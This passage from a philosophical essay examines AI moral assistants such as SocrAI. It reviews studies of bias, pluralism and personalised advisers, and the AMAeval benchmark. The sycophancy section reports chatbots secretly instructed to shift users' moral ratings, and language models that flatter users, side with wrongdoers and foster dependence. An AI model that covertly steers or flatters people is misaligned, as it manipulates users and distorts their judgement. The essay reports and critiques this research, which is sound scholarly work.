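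*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden persuasion. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for acts they had judged leniently and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for acts they had judged strictly. Both changes persisted for two weeks.

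This study is weaker evidence than it seems. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. Ratings of the comparison scenarios stayed stable, but they started near the middle, so they do little to rule out drift as the explanation. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Participants also found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but it is indirect evidence at best.

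None of these programs was much like SocrAI. The closest comparison may be *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which a chatbot argued against whatever participants had just decided about the trolley cases. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. SocrAI would also challenge people's first answers. If this many people change their minds when challenged, the designer has considerable power in choosing which answers to challenge and how hard. Researchers could measure this power by giving similar users two versions of SocrAI that both meet Lara's standards but ask different questions. If the two groups reached systematically different conclusions, the questions would be steering them.

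### Flattery and commercial chatbots

A chatbot can also distort someone's judgement by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. Developers have since replaced many of these models, which included GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

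In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many participants called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". Because the critical chatbot disapproved of what people had done, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from flattery.

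Lara's precautions against emotional influence would probably not prevent this. In another experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues gave the replies either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on people's moral judgements, so flattery worked as well in a neutral tone as in a warm one. However, they tested written replies to imagined situations, and Lara was mainly worried about attachment to robots that people live with. A bigger problem for SocrAI is that users often took neutral replies as approval, so an assistant that withholds its verdict might lead Marta to think that keeping quiet is fine.

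Flattery also fits poorly with the first mark of manipulation, because the flatterer appeals to the user's own view. Any aim alien to the user is the company's, if it profits from keeping her talking. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery, since users prefer it and training rewards whatever immediately satisfies them. Teng and colleagues add that companies are beginning to put advertising into chatbots.

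Commercial chatbots meet Lara's precautions only in part. A text chatbot has no face or body, and users can ask it for its sources. But people also use these chatbots for emotional support, which is far from the purely intellectual exercise Lara wants, and the companies that make them have commercial reasons to please users. SocrAI would at least question Marta's first answer instead of praising it, but a company that sold it would have to compete with products that tell her she is right.

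## Built-in bias and the plurality of values

An assistant could mislead Marta even if its makers didn't want to steer or flatter her. It might have a bias they never noticed, or one that came from its training text. Better data and testing could reduce such biases. But people also disagree about what matters, and no amount of testing will make one set of values suit everyone. An assistant that ranked honesty above loyalty would be wrong for many users even if it applied that ranking without error.

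### Bias, errors and the ideal observer

In the *Daimon* note, Rueda himself criticizes advocates of AI-assisted moral enhancement for largely ignoring AI's biases and errors. He counts discriminatory bias among the greatest worries about the technology, and adds that it is hard to say who is responsible when a system makes a wrong prediction or recommendation. He credits Lara with accepting in 2021 that fallible programmers could make errors that would harm moral enhancement.

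This acknowledgement was only partial. Lara still expected a machine to be more neutral than a human teacher, provided nobody manipulated it, because it would lack the biased emotions that evolution gave people. He saw that a design might sway users' emotions even if the designers intended no bias. His ban on human form and imitated feelings addresses that risk, but not the risk of biased data. A language model learns from what people have written, so it can reproduce their prejudices without having any emotions.

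Rueda drew a similar conclusion about the ideal observer, the imagined impartial judge in Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. He told Nautilus that hoping to use AI to bring people closer to this ideal is problematic because many of AI's biases closely resemble human ones. Volkman and Gabriels also question the ideal itself, which has few supporters among moral philosophers. They argue that emotion can drive moral progress. Rosa Parks broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and anger at injustice fuelled the movement that followed. An AI that consistently upheld existing laws and norms could hold back such progress.

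Neither Rueda nor Lara says who should answer for an assistant's mistakes. The user might be responsible, since SocrAI leaves the decision to her. That seems fair when she can judge the program's contribution herself, as with a question about how two cases differ, but less fair when the program gets a fact wrong. If SocrAI wrongly told Marta that the firm's rules allowed her friend's claims, much of the blame would belong to whoever built or maintained it. Developers would also struggle to find such faults in advance. *Limitations of Computational Morality* contrasts chatbots with cancer-detection systems, which developers can test for safety because they have one narrow purpose, whereas a chatbot may act as a partner, a therapist or an adviser.

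Researchers have begun to measure which values language models favour. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) identified 145 scenarios in which the models answered consistently, and traced their choices to 11 principles, such as not killing. It also reports that the models argue more persuasively for views that match their own. Lara wants SocrAI to present the widest possible range of defensible positions neutrally, but a model could describe each position accurately and still argue more persuasively for the one it favours.

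Models differ in their biases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* cites Rao and colleagues, who found that developers align most models with mainly Western moral principles. But *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found little agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. It also describes a style of advice that models share, in which they tend to validate the user, hedge and avoid harm, and suggests that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. Two chatbots might therefore give Marta similar reassurance but different views about her friend.

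### Disagreement and procedural standards

Rodríguez-López and Rueda discuss the objection that if moral philosophers disagree deeply, other people have no reason to follow any human moral expert. They reply that such disagreement is overrated, because different theories often lead to the same conclusion and many disputes are about facts. They see no more disagreement in ethics than in other fields, and they point to shared convictions, such as the belief that it is wrong to cause gratuitous suffering to beings with moral status. Where experts do differ, people can consult several, as they do with doctors and lawyers.

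This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement rules out moral expertise, but it is less helpful to someone choosing an assistant. Rodríguez-López and Rueda themselves say that people need advice when familiar rules conflict or don't cover the case. Moral theories are more likely to diverge in those cases. Even in their example of agreement, people still disagree about which beings have moral status.

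For AI, they answer instead that SocrAI improves how people reason without favouring any substantive position. Lara took this approach partly from Owen Schaefer and Savulescu, who drew on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Schaefer and Savulescu looked for standards, including logic, clear concepts and accurate facts, that would make moral judgements more reliable without assuming any moral principle.

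Lara considers the objection that such standards lead to scepticism. Without a substantive value to measure progress by, a user might become better at arguing without becoming morally better, like a pupil of the sophists. He replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail a test of consistency, conceptual precision and factual support. Several irreconcilable positions would pass, so he accepts pluralism, but he denies that every position is acceptable. He thinks pluralism helps, because a user who sees a wide range of defensible views can more easily form her own.

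Lara doesn't name a position that his standards would exclude, but one example might be denying a group equal rights on the grounds that its members are less intelligent, which is a factual claim that SocrAI could check. A well-informed egoist who is happy for everyone else to be an egoist too would be much harder to fault. Volkman and Gabriels discuss a similar worry from the philosopher Michał Klincewicz, that users who start with the wrong values may become more consistently wrong. They think he overstates it. If people were so wrong that clarity and knowledge could not help them, they would need a machine to obey, and few philosophers want that.

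### The dilemma and the AI mentors

Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma for any assistant that leaves the decision to the user. If it only helps people apply the values they already hold, it respects pluralism but improves them little. If it pushes them towards a particular moral view, those who reject that view must either obey the machine or carry on as before, and for them the assistant has become the kind of machine that decides on people's behalf.

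Galatolo and colleagues make the related argument in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an advisor model which helps people follow principles they already accept risks becoming an echo chamber. Giubilini and Savulescu would exclude some principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, but whoever decides which to exclude is already taking a moral position.

SocrAI partly avoids the first half of the dilemma because it questions users' values as well as helping to apply them. Volkman and Gabriels consider this an improvement but find SocrAI's moral outlook too thin. They write that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They also quote the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who considers a moral theory inadequate if a clever adolescent could apply it.

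Volkman and Gabriels would replace the single neutral assistant with several AI mentors, each trained on a different tradition. A virtual Socrates, Epictetus or Confucius would argue with the user and perhaps with the others, and the user would keep control of the conversation. They compare this to science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose their biases. Developers could build the mentors one at a time. As early evidence that such mentors are possible, they cite a version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, whose output Dennett experts often mistook for his own.

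Volkman and Gabriels published this in March 2023, after Rodríguez-López and Rueda's article, and Rueda does not seem to have replied. A defender of SocrAI could point out that the mentors only shift the problem to the choice of which traditions to include and whose reading of Confucius to use. Volkman and Gabriels allow competing mentors within a tradition, but they also want the collection as a whole to come close to the neutrality of an excellent librarian. Their design still has a clear advantage, because a user who talks to a Stoic mentor knows which views it will favor.

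Simpler versions already exist. AI and Faith describes assistants built on Buddhist, Stoic and Christian principles, and argues that openly declaring a commitment is more honest than claiming to be neutral. In Scientific American, Christian Terwiesch, who has studied AI ethical advice, says that a single language model can advise from several perspectives by adopting different personas. That is easier than building a separate assistant for each tradition, but the personas share the same training. If the model argues better for some views than for others, a debate between its Stoic and Confucian personas may be unfair.

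### How neutral is SocrAI?

SocrAI's check for ethical plausibility is a likely place for hidden commitments. Somebody has to decide which ethical theories count as the main ones, and the warning about departing from common sense or the law favours established opinion. In Alabama in 1955, such a program would have asked Rosa Parks to justify keeping her seat before it asked the passenger who wanted it to justify taking it. Lara and Deckers could reply that a warning doesn't settle the question and that Parks had excellent reasons to give, but she would still have had to justify herself more than the other passenger did.

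Lara also requires moral values to be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Marta could meet this requirement and still protect her friend by arguing that anyone in her position may put a friend first. But some people think duties to friends and family need no such justification, and Lara's standard rules out their view from the start. The standard also depends on who counts as "everyone", which people dispute in arguments about animals or abortion.

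Even the demand for reasons may favour some moral outlooks. Volkman and Gabriels describe experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, with consent and contraception. Most condemned it, and many still did after repeatedly failing to justify their judgement. Volkman and Gabriels explain that Western, educated societies give people little practice in articulating reasons based on sanctity, loyalty or authority. Socratic questioning would put particular pressure on such judgements, and whether abandoning them is an improvement is itself a moral question. Similarly, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that an emphasis on logical argument may favour cognitivism, the theory that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, and may leave too little room for emotion.

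In the *Daimon* note, Rueda himself observes that attempts to define moral enhancement neutrally reopen disputes about what morality is or should be. This is a reason to doubt that SocrAI is neutral, but he did not apply it to SocrAI, and a year later he and Rodríguez-López relied on its neutrality. It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that SocrAI takes fewer sides than an assistant that recommends what to do, since most moral outlooks have some use for accurate facts and clear concepts.

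### Personalised and general advisors

Another response to pluralism is to give each person her own adviser. Giubilini and colleagues object that earlier designs treat a person's values as fixed, even though experience and choices keep changing them. Their proposed language model, iSAGE, would learn from material the user selects, such as her reflections on ethical topics, her social media posts and transcripts of her conversations about dilemmas. It might also infer values from her behaviour. The model would then act as a "digital ethical twin" and show her what she seems to care about.

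The echo-chamber objection applies here too, although Giubilini and colleagues also want iSAGE to help users reflect on who they wish to become. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* describes a further difficulty, the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser must base its advice on some version of the user, and it is unclear whether it should keep adjusting to her current values and aspirations or hold to a more stable reference point. If Marta grew more cynical after a year in a dishonest office, an adviser that kept adjusting to her values would give more cynical advice.

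The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that any AI can take over moral thinking. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), he notes that truths about a subject like geography fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, everyone should believe it. A language model can use the connections between such truths to fill gaps in its data and correct errors. Queloz argues that moral truths mostly don't fit together in this way. A model therefore has fewer connections to use in ethics, and individuals have to decide more for themselves.

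In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Leuenberger argues that the personal nature of practical decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers to personalised ones. An adviser that tries to predict what a user would decide leaves less of the decision to the user. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz accepts the case against personalisation but argues that general advisers are limited too, because ethics is not systematic.

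Queloz's argument gives Rueda some support, since SocrAI leaves the decision to the user. But the argument also challenges one of SocrAI's standards, which is to point out when a user's judgements rest on conflicting principles. If moral truths don't form a system, both judgements may be right, and pressing the user to choose one principle would make her judgement worse. SocrAI could avoid this by asking about the conflict without treating it as an error.

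Queloz later added a political objection in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). He warns that personalised advisers may turn structural injustice into a matter of self-improvement. An underpaid worker, for instance, might get help becoming more patient when her real problem is her wages. Among other safeguards, he wants people to be able to publicly contest the norms such advisers apply.

### Testing models as moral assistants

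Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to test whether language models can do the reasoning a moral assistant needs. In their framework, the assistant lists the possible actions in a dilemma and their likely consequences. It then works out what an abstract value requires in that situation and checks each consequence against that requirement. In Marta's case, loyalty might require her to speak to her friend first, and going straight to the compliance office would violate that requirement.

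The benchmark covers the last two steps. Galatolo and colleagues call the first abductive, because the model starts from the premise that a person is loyal and generates a rule that would make her loyal if she followed it. The second step, checking the consequences, is deductive. They used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to write the dilemmas and the reasoning, including plausible but wrong arguments. Human judges from a pool of eight rated the results. Eighteen openly available models then rated the same reasoning and produced their own, which a classifier trained on the human ratings marked as good or bad. The overall score averages a model's results on these two tasks and subtracts up to about ten points for ratings far from the judges'.

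| Model | Rating how a rule follows from a value (F1) | Rating how a rule applies (F1) | Own rules marked good | Own applications marked good | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 34.4 | 70.1 | 70.1% | 96.7% | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.6 | 66.5 | 80.4% | 98.1% | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.9 | 68.8 | 47.2% | 89.7% | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.9 | 45.0 | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.5 |

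F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The first two models had the highest overall scores of the eighteen, and the last had the lowest. All four were better at judging how a rule applies than at judging whether it follows from a value. That weakness matters for pluralism because two people who both value loyalty can still disagree about what it requires.

The exact scores deserve little weight. The classifier matched the human ratings only 75% of the time, and it was a small Qwen model, so Qwen's narrow lead may mean nothing. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models and reasoning models, and models have advanced since. *Artificial Persons* (2026) says that frontier models can explain all the major systems of moral and political philosophy well enough to pass a graduate examination, and that their judgments of new cases stay more consistent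 than typical people's when the wording changes.

Better tests are still needed. *Position* (2026) argues that most evaluations measure what models value but not whether they can work out what a norm requires in a particular case. *MoReBench* (2025) examines how models reason as well as what they conclude. In one of its scenarios, an AI chess coach must decide whether to give fewer suggestions to students who have come to depend on it.

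Galatolo and colleagues took their list of values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgement. They say a real assistant should accept any set of values from "the relevant moral authorities", but do not explain who those would be. If the authorities were the leaders of Marta's church, her assistant would use their values even where she disagreed with them.

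### Published values

The developer of a commercial chatbot chooses its values, and leading developers now publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and covers honesty, users' well-being and avoiding harm. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. According to *Artificial Persons*, frontier models can follow long documents of this kind.

These chatbots are not neutral in Lara's sense, since concern for people's well-being and avoiding harm are substantive values. But publishing the documents lets users see some of the commitments behind the advice they get, and gives critics a standard to compare a model's behaviour with. It can't reveal biases the developer hasn't noticed. It also only partly meets Queloz's demand, because people can criticise the documents but the companies decide what goes into them.
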